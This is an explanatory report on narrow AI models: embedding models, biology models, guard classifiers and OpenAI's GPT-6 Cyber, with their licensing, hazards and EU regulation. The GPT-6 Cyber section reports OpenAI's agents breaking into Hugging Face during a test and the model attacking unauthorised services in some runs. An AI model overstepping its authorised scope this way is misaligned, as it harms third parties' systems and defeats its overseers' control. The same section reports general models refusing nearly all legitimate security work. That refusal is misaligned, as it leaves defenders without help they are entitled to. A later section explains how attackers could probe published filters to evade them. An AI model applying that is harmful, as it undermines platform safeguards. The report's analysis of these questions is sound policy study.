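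Google released EmbeddingGemma on 4 September 2025 for use on people's own devices, even without an internet connection (Choi and Dua, 2025, *Introducing EmbeddingGemma*). The model has 308 million weights, and a compressed version runs in less than 200 megabytes of memory.

EmbeddingGemma began as a small version of Gemma 3. Google retrained it as an encoder paired with a decoder that generates text, then kept only the encoder. Like Privacy Filter, the encoder uses the words on both sides of each token. EmbeddingGemma averages the encoder's output over all the tokens, and two final layers turn the average into 768 numbers.

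Starting from Gemma made a large difference. In a test on multilingual tasks, a model that started from this encoder scored 60.4, compared with 59.7 for one that started directly from Gemma 3 and 45.2 for one that started from random weights.

EmbeddingGemma is narrow by construction, since it outputs only numbers, and anyone who wants a model that writes can simply download Gemma 3.

Users can also shorten the vectors to their first 512, 256 or 128 numbers. This works because Google applied the training losses to the shortened vectors as well as the full ones, a technique called Matryoshka learning. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 10 million passages take up about 31 gigabytes at full length and 5 gigabytes at 128 numbers.

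Shortening EmbeddingGemma's embeddings can hurt search considerably, although Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page says that doing so in the current version cuts storage up to sixfold "with minimal quality degradation". When the first version's embeddings were cut to 128 numbers, its average multilingual score fell only from 61.2 to 58.2, but its score on search tasks fell from 62.5 to 55.3, and on English search tasks from 55.7 to 46.0. A company that mainly needs search should probably keep at least 256 numbers.

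These scores come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tasks such as search, classification and grouping similar texts. Its multilingual part has 131 tasks in more than 250 languages. In September 2025, EmbeddingGemma ranked eighth on that part among models of any size and first among those with fewer than 500 million weights.

### What passed from the closed model to the open one

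Google trained EmbeddingGemma partly by distillation from Gemini Embedding, a closed model it offers as a hosted service. Both models turned the same text into a vector, and an extra loss penalised the distance between the two vectors. Google applied this loss to queries, right answers and hard negatives. This gives the small model much more information than a "relevant" or "irrelevant" label, because each text comes with a full vector of target values.

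EmbeddingGemma learned to imitate only the vectors that Gemini Embedding produces, so its own vectors capture much of the same information about which texts are alike, but it did not gain Gemini's ability to write, reason and follow instructions. Google also reused synthetic training examples from Gemini Embedding, but did not release the closed model's weights.

Google has good reason to do it this way. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, explain that Google made its newer hosted model by training Gemini itself further. Publishing that model would mean publishing an altered copy of Gemini's weights, much as publishing gpt-4o-transcribe might have released part of GPT-4o. (Amodei's objection to distillation concerns outsiders who copy a company's model without permission, whereas Google owns both models here.)

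Distillation also has limits, which Google measured while developing EmbeddingGemma 2, released on 6 October 2026 and announced in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026). The technical report, also titled *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), shows that Google used about four-fifths of the training tokens almost entirely to train the model to imitate Gemini Embedding 2, then dropped imitation and switched to contrastive training. In a test with an intermediate version, contrastive training raised the score on images, video and documents from 52.3 to 55.5, while more imitation with about the same computing power left it at 52.3.

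The switch also moved EmbeddingGemma 2's vectors away from its teacher's, so a company can't index its documents with the hosted model and then search them with the open one.

### Hosted and open alternatives

The second version accepts text, images, audio and video, and represents them all as vectors in the same space, so a user can find a video clip with a written question. It has 744 million weights, but someone who needs only text can load just 271 million of them. The table gives average MTEB scores.

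| Model | Weights | Multilingual text | English text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | open, 308M | 61.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | open, 271M for text | 61.4 | 68.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | open, 596M | 64.3 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| Jina v5 Omni Nano | open, 986M | 65.5 | 71.1 | – |
| Gemini Embedding | closed | 68.4 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | closed | 69.9 | – | 84.0 |
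| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | closed | 58.9 | 66.4 | 65.7 |

(OpenAI's code score leaves out one of the twelve tasks. Without that task, the first EmbeddingGemma scored 68.1.)

Google's best hosted model beats its open one by 8.5 points on multilingual text and 5.3 on code. Both EmbeddingGemma models beat OpenAI's hosted model in all three columns, though that model dates from January 2024. The gap was largest in a test that matched queries in 20 mostly South Asian languages with English passages. The first EmbeddingGemma scored 47.7 on that test, OpenAI's model 18.8 and Gemini Embedding 64.3.

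Among small open models, Jina's is better than EmbeddingGemma 2 for text in general, but EmbeddingGemma 2 is very good at finding code. On the code leaderboard, it beat every other model with fewer than 4 billion weights and came within two points of the leader, which is 28 times its size. Google's tables for text include only models with fewer than a billion weights, so a company with powerful servers should also test larger open models.

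EmbeddingGemma 2 scores slightly lower than the first version on English text, so a law firm with an archive of English documents has little reason to switch. But it could remove the need to transcribe recordings before searching them. On a test of spoken queries, it scored 69.5 when it processed the audio directly and 57.6 when it received a transcript from a speech recogniser, partly because a wrongly transcribed word can produce the wrong search results.

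The second version also has a simpler licence, Apache 2.0. Google's *EmbeddingGemma model card* lists the first version under the Gemma terms, which also apply to ShieldGemma.

### When a hosted embedding model shuts down

Two embedding models can both place "refund" near "money back" while using different numbers to represent them. The tenth number in one model's vectors has no particular connection with the tenth in another's. Google's *Embeddings* guide calls the vectors of its two Gemini embedding models "incompatible" and tells customers who upgrade to reprocess all their existing data.

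A shutdown forces the same work on customers who don't want to upgrade. They still have their document vectors, but every new search needs a query vector, and only the retired model can produce one that matches. A search page can therefore stop working as soon as the model is shut down, even if none of its documents have changed.

Google has already retired models in this way. It launched text-embedding-004 in April 2024 and set a shutdown date of 14 January 2026 for developers using its Gemini API, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*. In February 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum why requests to it and an older model were failing (*404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*). The reply confirmed that Google had deprecated both and recommended Gemini Embedding. Google Cloud customers have longer. In May 2026, Google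 Cloud's *model versions* page listed 1 April 2027 as the retirement date for text-embedding-004 and several other embedding models.

The fee for processing an archive again is often small. Gemini Embedding cost $0.15 per million tokens in July 2025, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*. At that price, processing 10 million passages of 500 tokens each would cost $750, or half that with slower batch processing. An archive a hundred times larger would cost $75,000.

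The remaining work could easily cost more than the fee. The company has to build a second index while the first is still running, check that searches still return sensible results, and choose new similarity thresholds. It also needs the original texts, because it can't process the archive again from the vectors alone.

A company that uses EmbeddingGemma can keep running the same copy for as long as it likes, so it only has to process its archive again if it decides to move to another model.

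There may be ways to avoid the work altogether. Schechter Vera and colleagues cite research that translates one model's vectors into another's, even without access to the original model, though a translated archive would need careful testing. When Jina added images and audio to its text model, it left the text model's weights unchanged, so customers could keep their existing text vectors. Google left only the audio encoder unchanged. It trained the text model and the image encoder further, reasoning that freezing a text model seems to limit how well it handles mixed material. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores much higher than Jina's model on images (57.3 against 31.6) and video, but Jina's is better at finding pages in visual documents such as slides and PDFs.

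### Privacy and stored vectors

An open embedding model lets a hospital search its records without sending the records or the queries to Google. However, the vectors can reveal much of the original text, whether the model is open or closed, because they have to preserve the text's meaning to be useful for search. Someone who steals a database of vectors can train another model to reconstruct the likely wording, or guess a sentence, compute its vector and compare it with the stolen ones.

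Open weights make such guessing easier, since the thief can test any number of sentences without paying or leaving a record on a developer's servers. Keeping a model closed is only a partial defence, because a thief could pay for access, and the translation methods might remove the need for access at all.

The hospital should therefore protect its vectors as carefully as the records, and delete a record's vector along with the record. It could also run Privacy Filter on the text before making the vectors. That would keep most names and phone numbers out of the database, but staff could no longer search it by patient name.

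## AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome and GPT-6 Cyber: specialised models in hazardous fields

AlphaFold 3 is about as narrow as EmbeddingGemma, which comes from the same company. EmbeddingGemma can only output lists of numbers, used mostly to search documents, and AlphaFold 3 can only output the positions of atoms in molecules. But in AlphaFold 3's field, knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help someone design a toxin, so the hazards of a model's field can matter more than its breadth.

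Google and OpenAI restrict several specialised models more tightly than the general models they publish. Google's stated reasons for restricting its biology models were mostly commercial. OpenAI's main stated reason for restricting GPT-6 Cyber, its model for finding security holes in software, is the risk of misuse.

### What the two biology models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules fit together, including proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Given a bacterial protein and a possible antibiotic, for example, it can produce a three-dimensional picture of the antibiotic sitting in a pocket on the protein's surface.

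AlphaGenome predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Kohli and Avsec (2026) explain in *AlphaGenome Atlas* that only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and that scientists know much less about the other 98%. Some of that 98% controls when genes are active and how strongly. AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA at once and predicts thousands of measurements, such as a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the original DNA and on a copy with one letter changed, then compares the predictions. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models on 25 of 26 tests of such effects, according to Nature Asia's *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する*.

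Like EmbeddingGemma, both models are narrow by construction.

### AlphaFold 3's first release and the protest

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in 2021, and the next year it lifted a ban on commercial use of the weights. Other researchers extended the code to design proteins and to predict how several proteins assemble. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University helped build OpenFold, a version that people can retrain, and used it to study how AlphaFold generalises. After training only on proteins with one common kind of fold, the helix, OpenFold could still roughly predict another, the sheet.

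When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. It offered a free web server for non-commercial use, limited to ten predictions a day. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that Google DeepMind later raised the limit to 20. At that rate, a laboratory would have needed 500 days to test one protein against 10,000 possible partners. The server also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so outside researchers could not check one of the paper's main claims, about how well the model handled new drugs.

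Scientists protested within days in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that the journal had let a company publish claims that others could not test. One of the letter's writers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning this into working software would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

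After the first 500 signatures, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. The code appeared on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that it was for non-commercial use only, and that to get the weights they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could apply.

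### Safety or commerce?

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper without code. She told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors in such cases, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She was describing *Nature*'s policy, not Google DeepMind's reasons for withholding the code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article, points out that Google DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason.

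The company initially said that a server struck the right balance between access for research and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, both for itself and with pharmaceutical companies, and a rival with the weights could have done the same.

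John Jumper of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety, and had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk. But that conclusion supports releasing the model more widely, so it can't explain the restrictions.

The November 2024 terms don't look designed mainly for safety either. An approved academic can run the model on a private computer, where Google DeepMind can't see what molecules they enter, but a drug company can't have the weights at all, even if it has strict security. The approval form gives Google DeepMind a record of who asked for a copy, though, which has some safety value.

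The restrictions also held back the technology only briefly. In November 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of the same kind with similar accuracy, under a licence that allows commercial use. Google DeepMind still restricts who can use its weights, but others can now use Boltz-1 to predict how a drug and a protein fit together.

### AlphaGenome's terms, and MedGemma's

AlphaGenome followed a similar path with less conflict. It began in June 2025 as a hosted service, free for non-commercial use. Google DeepMind has since published the code under Apache 2.0 and offers the weights through its *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* page.

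The weights have much stricter conditions than the code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) limit them to universities, nonprofits, government bodies and similar organisations. A company can't use them even for non-commercial research, unless the work is journalism. Nobody may use them for clinical purposes, or to train other machine-learning models except as the terms expressly permit. Users may pass on copies under the same terms, so Google DeepMind may not know who has one.

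Google can also end a user's rights to AlphaGenome's weights and require the user to delete every copy. It can't check whether the user has done so, but a university would probably comply. This makes the weights riskier to rely on for a long project than EmbeddingGemma 2's, which are licensed under Apache 2.0.

Little of this document concerns safety. It bans "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities" and mentions instructions for making illegal substances, but it has no rules specific to pathogens or toxins. Most of its restrictions concern commerce. The terms don't explain why companies are banned, but it is probably to protect Google's own drug discovery business.

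Google has released MedGemma more openly. It made this family of medical models from Gemma 3 and first published it in May 2025. The 4-billion-parameter version takes text and medical images and can, for example, draft a report on a chest X-ray. In Google's test, a radiologist judged that 81% of its chest X-ray reports would lead to similar treatment to the original reports. Developers may download the weights and use them commercially, but Google tells them to validate and adapt the models before using them with patients.

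| Model | First release | Weights now | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | code and weights, 2021 | public | anyone, including companies |
| AlphaFold 3 | web server, May 2024 | on request | approved academics; others can use the server non-commercially |
| AlphaGenome | hosted service, June 2025 | downloadable | non-commercial organisations, and journalists |
| MedGemma | weights, May 2025 | public | anyone, including companies, with conditions on medical use |
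| GPT-6 Cyber | hosted service, November 2026 | closed | approved security customers |

MedGemma is the broadest of Google's four models in the table. It is narrow only in purpose, since it writes text and can still attempt many of Gemma 3's general tasks. Companies can use it, but they can't get the weights of AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome, which do far less. This makes sense for safety, because a wrong X-ray report can seriously hurt a patient but isn't a weapon, and Gemma 3 was already public. It also makes commercial sense, because MedGemma encourages hospitals and software companies to build on Google's technology. Developers therefore don't simply publish their narrowest models, but this pattern doesn't show that they choose which to publish based on hazard.

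### How dangerous are biological tools in general?

Google's models are a small part of the field. In September 2025, RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They rated 57 of the most capable tools, used for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens, on how much each tool's abilities could help someone cause harm and how advanced and accessible it was.

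Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open. This is evidence against the idea that a specialised model is safe because it can't do much else. However, the ratings are expert judgements about potential misuse, and nobody measured how much the tools helped an attacker. The researchers also picked leading tools, so the 23% doesn't apply to the thousands of ordinary models that biologists use.

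In a larger sample of 375 biological models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found safeguards in only 3%, or about 11. One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, an American nonprofit, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA. Unlike a rule enforced on a server, this also limits what downloaded copies can do, at least until somebody trains them further.

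The 3% figure is easy to overinterpret because some models, such as one that predicts crop yields from plant DNA, may not need any safeguards. It would be more useful to know what share of the riskiest models have safeguards and whether those safeguards work. Still, developers of general chatbots routinely test them for biological risks and train them to refuse dangerous requests, while most developers of biological tools seem to do nothing comparable. Many of these tool developers are university groups without a safety team.

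A rule based only on a model's size or general ability would probably miss many of these tools. AlphaFold 3, for example, would do badly on any test of general knowledge because it can't answer questions.

### Experiments, materials and skill

The main argument against worrying about these tools is that turning a prediction into a working product takes much more work. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe made this point about drugs soon after the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared. GEN quotes him as saying that structure predictions are useful but don't lead directly to a drug, a better idea of what a drug should target, or a better chance of passing toxicity tests. If a company with skilled staff and legal access to materials still needs years to turn a good prediction into a medicine, someone working in secret should find it hard to turn one into a weapon.

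Other people can also intervene at the physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, although not every company does. Laboratories can control who uses their equipment. These defences work the same way whether an idea came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

But a tool can reduce an obstacle without removing it. Suppose a drug company would normally make and test 1,000 candidate molecules, and a model narrows them down to 20. The company still needs chemists, equipment and materials for the 20, but it has saved 98% of the work. A harmful project could save work in the same way. The people who would gain most already have a laboratory and training, so the argument is more reassuring about amateurs than about a state or a well-funded group. A state could also build its own tools, so any one public release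 would make less difference to it.

The argument will weaken if automated laboratories, or general models that coach people through experiments, make the physical steps easier. Amodei's point about the slowness of biological defences still applies, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack could matter. A fairly relaxed view of AlphaFold 3 seems justified, since similar models are already public and structure prediction is only one step in a long process. That view shouldn't be extended automatically to tools in the index's highest group.

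### GPT-6 Cyber

An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security hole, requires no laboratory work. It can do damage as soon as somebody runs it, and copying it costs nothing. This makes a specialised hacking model more worrying than its narrow purpose suggests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, then a recent flagship, further trained to find security holes and prove that they are real. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity holes in the Firefox browser. They also produced working exploits for 948 holes in Linux's core software, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine.

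OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its internal risk scale and one above "High". At first, only selected, approved customers can use it, through Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's security programme for simulated attacks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. Riley (2026) adds in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that API requests must come from approved networks by default. Customers also face extra identity and account checks and more monitoring, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

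Approval for OpenAI's security programmes isn't automatic. An earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, lists the factors considered: the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. The last factor probably favours a company that maintains widely used software over a hobbyist.

OpenAI limits access to the model because attackers could use it too, but offers it because ordinary models refuse a lot of legitimate work. For example, a company's security staff may need to break into their own server to find out what an intruder could do, and their request looks much the same as a criminal's. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the previous generation's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of an internal set of advanced security requests, while the general model it came from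 completed 1.5%. OpenAI now relies less on limiting what its models will do and more on checking who is asking, a shift that Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described in April.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest here. GPT-6 Cyber is its fourth security model of the year, and Shao describes security as an important route to more business customers. But OpenAI's conditions fit the stated danger fairly well, unlike the ban on companies in AlphaGenome's terms. They select users by identity and purpose, and the intended users include companies.

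OpenAI also trained the model to attack only systems its user has authorised. This became urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the new test, the model has a difficult task and is surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no such attacks.

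This test measures whether the model strays from its assignment, not what happens when a customer lies about having permission to attack a system, so OpenAI also needs the identity checks and monitoring. If the weights were public, neither would work, and people could train the model to ignore its limits.

Publishing GPT-6 Cyber would also release an altered copy of Astra, presumably with most of its general ability intact. GPT-6 Cyber is narrow only in purpose, and much of its danger comes from Astra, so it isn't a clean example of a narrow but dangerous model. OpenAI reports that it beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, but Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. That GPT-6 Cyber refuses less often may matter as much as any extra skill.

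Approved customers give up some privacy for this access. In late October, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that OpenAI would learn their methods and compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told Johnson that members could still opt out of training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A security firm that doesn't want OpenAI to see its work at all has to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

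## What risks the narrow releases add

Much of GPT-6 Cyber's danger comes from the closed flagship model it was built on. OpenAI, Google and Meta built most of their published tools from less capable models. The table compares the main cases by what each developer started from, whether people could already download that base, and whether the finished model can write free text.

| Model | Weights | Made from | Base already public? | Writes free text? | Main hazard |
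|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | public | gpt-oss | yes | yes | enforces any policy, including a censor's |
| Llama Guard 4 | public | Llama 4 Scout | yes | yes | violations it misses |
| ShieldGemma | public | Gemma 2 | yes | yes | violations it misses |
| MedGemma | public | Gemma 3 | yes | yes | wrong medical advice |
| EmbeddingGemma | public | Gemma 3 | yes | no | private text recovered from stored vectors |
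| Privacy Filter | public | a small OpenAI language model | apparently not | no | personal data left in "masked" text |
| Whisper | public | trained from scratch | – | only transcripts and translations | invented sentences |
| AlphaFold 3 | approved academics | trained from scratch | – | no | help in designing harmful molecules |
| GPT-6 Cyber | closed | GPT-6 Astra | no | yes | working exploits |

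### General capability

An attacker who retrains a narrow model for general work gets little more than the base model it was built from. If that base was already public, as it was for the models in the first five rows of the table, the attacker gains almost nothing.

gpt-oss-safeguard is the clearest example. It keeps nearly all of its base's general knowledge, but anyone who wanted a general model to misuse could already download gpt-oss, and by late 2026 could get much stronger open models.

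Further training can add a hazard that the base model didn't have, so a public base isn't enough to show that a release adds no risk. A company that trained gpt-oss on thousands of working exploits and published the result couldn't defend the release by pointing out that gpt-oss was already public. OpenAI therefore also needed its second argument, that it had trained the classifiers without additional biological or cybersecurity data.

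Measuring each release against what is already available can also hide the risk added by earlier releases. OpenAI took the larger risk when it published gpt-oss, and every model it derives from gpt-oss now looks safe by comparison. Risk can build up unnoticed in the same way over a series of general releases. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, the tenth is 63% more capable than the starting point. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning in their study of gpt-oss. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each release with what was public on a fixed earlier date.

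Releasing Privacy Filter needs a different justification, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its base model. Someone could retrain it to write text instead of choosing among its 33 labels, but the result would be a small language model at best. It uses only 50 million weights per token, while gpt-oss-20b, which is free to download, uses 72 times as many. The release therefore adds little risk, even if the base is unpublished.

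None of this reasoning covers AlphaFold 3, whose possible hazards are biological and don't depend on general ability.

### A capable tool made from a closed flagship

The hard case is a model that can still write freely, is built on a closed base model, and is about as capable as a flagship. GPT-6 Cyber is the only model in the table that fits this description, and OpenAI offers it only as a hosted service. No developer appears to have published the weights of such a model.

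Google and OpenAI have built narrow tools from closed general models, including Gemini Embedding 2 and apparently gpt-4o-transcribe, but they keep both of these closed. For the tools they publish, they start from an open base model, train from scratch, or use the closed model only to produce labels and other training targets. Privacy Filter comes closest to being an exception. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its closed Muse model and released it openly, but as a general model, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a harmless filter.

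This record is less reassuring than it looks, because commercial caution would produce the same pattern as concern for safety. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire, treats the two as separate motives for secrecy. Both are reasons to protect a current flagship, but either reason may weaken as a model ages. OpenAI might one day decide that GPT-4o has no commercial value left and publish gpt-4o-transcribe as a successor to Whisper. Whether that was risky would depend on how GPT-4o then compared with the best free models, which might well be stronger.

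If the closed base model is still stronger than any public model, the developer should treat publishing the tool as equivalent to publishing the base model. Before release, its own staff should try to retrain the tool for general and dangerous work, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Testing only how well the tool performs its intended job would miss the main risk, which is that others could retrain it in these ways.

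### Does publishing a filter help people get past it?

The usual objection to publishing a classifier is that anyone with the weights can study it offline for as long as they like, without the platform that uses it noticing. This objection does not concern the classifier's general ability.

People who favour disclosure often cite Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works because a key is short and easy to replace, so an army that loses one can issue another and keep its machines.

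A classifier has no such key. Its mistakes are in its weights, so every copy makes the same mistakes until somebody retrains it. Some ciphers have also withstood decades of public attack, while nobody knows how to build a classifier that makes no errors. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that publishing a classifier is harmless.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) offers a more useful guide. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, Swire introduced the problem with two clichés, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". His model separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, which the clichés conflate. Defenders include third parties who can adopt a good defence once they know about it. Publishing an encryption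 method gives attackers little help and attracts expert reviewers, so it improves security, whereas publishing a map of a minefield mostly helps the other army.

Swire adds that secrecy helps most against a first attack. It helps less if attackers can try again with little effort, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

The model supports disclosing a filter for forum comments. Secrecy wouldn't protect such a filter for long, because people constantly try to get past it and can see whether they succeeded. Disclosure also helps defenders a good deal, since small platforms get a filter they couldn't have built and outside researchers can find out how often it fails. The model supports withholding OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier, because few outsiders could lawfully test it or help improve it.

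The case for disclosure depends on somebody repairing the faults that reviewers find. Software projects issue patches, but Meta doesn't seem to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. Attackers keep learning about a classifier after its defenders stop improving it, and a weakness found in Llama Guard 4 today remains in every copy that nobody retrains.

Platforms can reduce the problem by retraining their copies on their own examples. The first Llama Guard's training run was small enough that a medium-sized company with labelled examples could afford something similar. The retrained copy would probably keep many of the original's blind spots, but an attacker could no longer be sure which ones. Platforms using gpt-oss-safeguard can create some of the same uncertainty without any training by keeping their written policy private.

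Platforms can also use several layers of defence. If two filters each miss 20% of violations, the pair misses 4% when their misses are unrelated and 20% when they miss the same messages. Real pairs probably fall in between, because many guard models were trained on the same public datasets. A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the errors are unrelated, the two together flag about 2%. User reports and limits on new accounts fail for different reasons than a language model does, so they may be a better second layer than another classifier.

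Finally, a developer can publish one classifier and run another. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard but runs Safety Reasoner on its own products, so studying the open model reveals less about the checks on those products. A small forum that runs the open model unchanged gets less protection from this arrangement than OpenAI does. The forum is probably still better off than with no filter, or with one it can't afford to maintain, which seems a good enough reason to publish classifiers for ordinary text moderation.

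### Censorship and surveillance

Because gpt-oss-safeguard follows any written policy, it will also follow harmful ones. A game forum can use it to find posts about cheating, and a government can use it to find criticism of the president, without labelled examples in either case. OpenAI's usage policy still applies, but OpenAI has little means of enforcing it.

The other tools have similar uses. Whisper can transcribe thousands of recorded phone calls, and EmbeddingGemma can search private messages for an idea the writers never named. Privacy Filter's software can list every personal detail it finds, with its category and position. A hospital can use that list to mask names and addresses, but someone else could use it to collect them.

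Poor accuracy limits these misuses less than it limits legitimate moderation. When banned messages are rare, most of what a classifier deletes may be harmless. A newspaper that moderated comments this way would lose readers. A censor might accept the mistakes, or even welcome them, because people tend to say less when they don't know what will get them into trouble.

How much risk the releases add depends on who misuses them. Large states already employ human censors and run keyword filters, and their engineers can give a policy to any open general model. Ordinary gpt-oss scored only a few points below gpt-oss-safeguard on public moderation tests, so withholding the classifier would hardly slow such a state down. An employer who wants to scan staff chats for talk of a union has fewer alternatives, and a free model with a tutorial makes the scanning noticeably easier. A developer that hosted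 the model could refuse such a customer if it found out, but it can't do so once it has published the weights.

### Trusting the tools too much

Over-reliance is probably a more common risk than evasion or censorship. De Bourcy and colleagues list it first among Privacy Filter's limitations and recommend using the model as only one of several layers of protection.

The filter can reduce or increase the exposure of personal details, depending on what its users would have done without it. In Sadani and Kumar's test, documents contained an average of 6.6 personal details, and the filter missed a quarter of them. At those rates, a clinic that filtered and shared 10,000 documents would hide 49,500 details and expose 16,500. That would be 49,500 fewer exposures than if it had shared the documents unmasked. But if the clinic shared them only because the filter seemed reliable, it would expose 16,500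 details that it would otherwise have kept private.

Legal duties may encourage the same mistake. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, describes a new EU ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A small company with an image generator might install ShieldGemma 2 and assume that it has met this duty. That classifier can recognise a sexually explicit picture, but it can't determine from the picture alone whether the person is real or has consented.

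### How EU law draws the line

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act doesn't base its rules on what a release adds to existing tools. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

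The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a two-part rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train it, and if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because it decided that some of the smaller models behind its earlier figure were research projects by non-commercial groups, which the Act wasn't meant to cover.

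A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a modern general model. Privacy Filter would need more than 300 trillion tokens, so it almost certainly falls below the threshold, and it can't generate language anyway.

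The rule has exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. The model passes both parts of the test, since a transcript is text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. Whisper should be excluded for the same reason, whatever its training compute was. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

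gpt-oss-safeguard has a harder time escaping. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. On that reading, the classifier is a later stage of gpt-oss, and OpenAI can't take it outside the rules by recommending it for only one job. The same reading produces an odd result for EmbeddingGemma, which Google derived from Gemma 3 but which can output only numbers. It might count as a stage of Gemma 3, or as a separate model that fails the language test. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects debate and litigation over which models are general enough.

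The rule is more lenient for a company that modifies someone else's model, which becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is normally a third of 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

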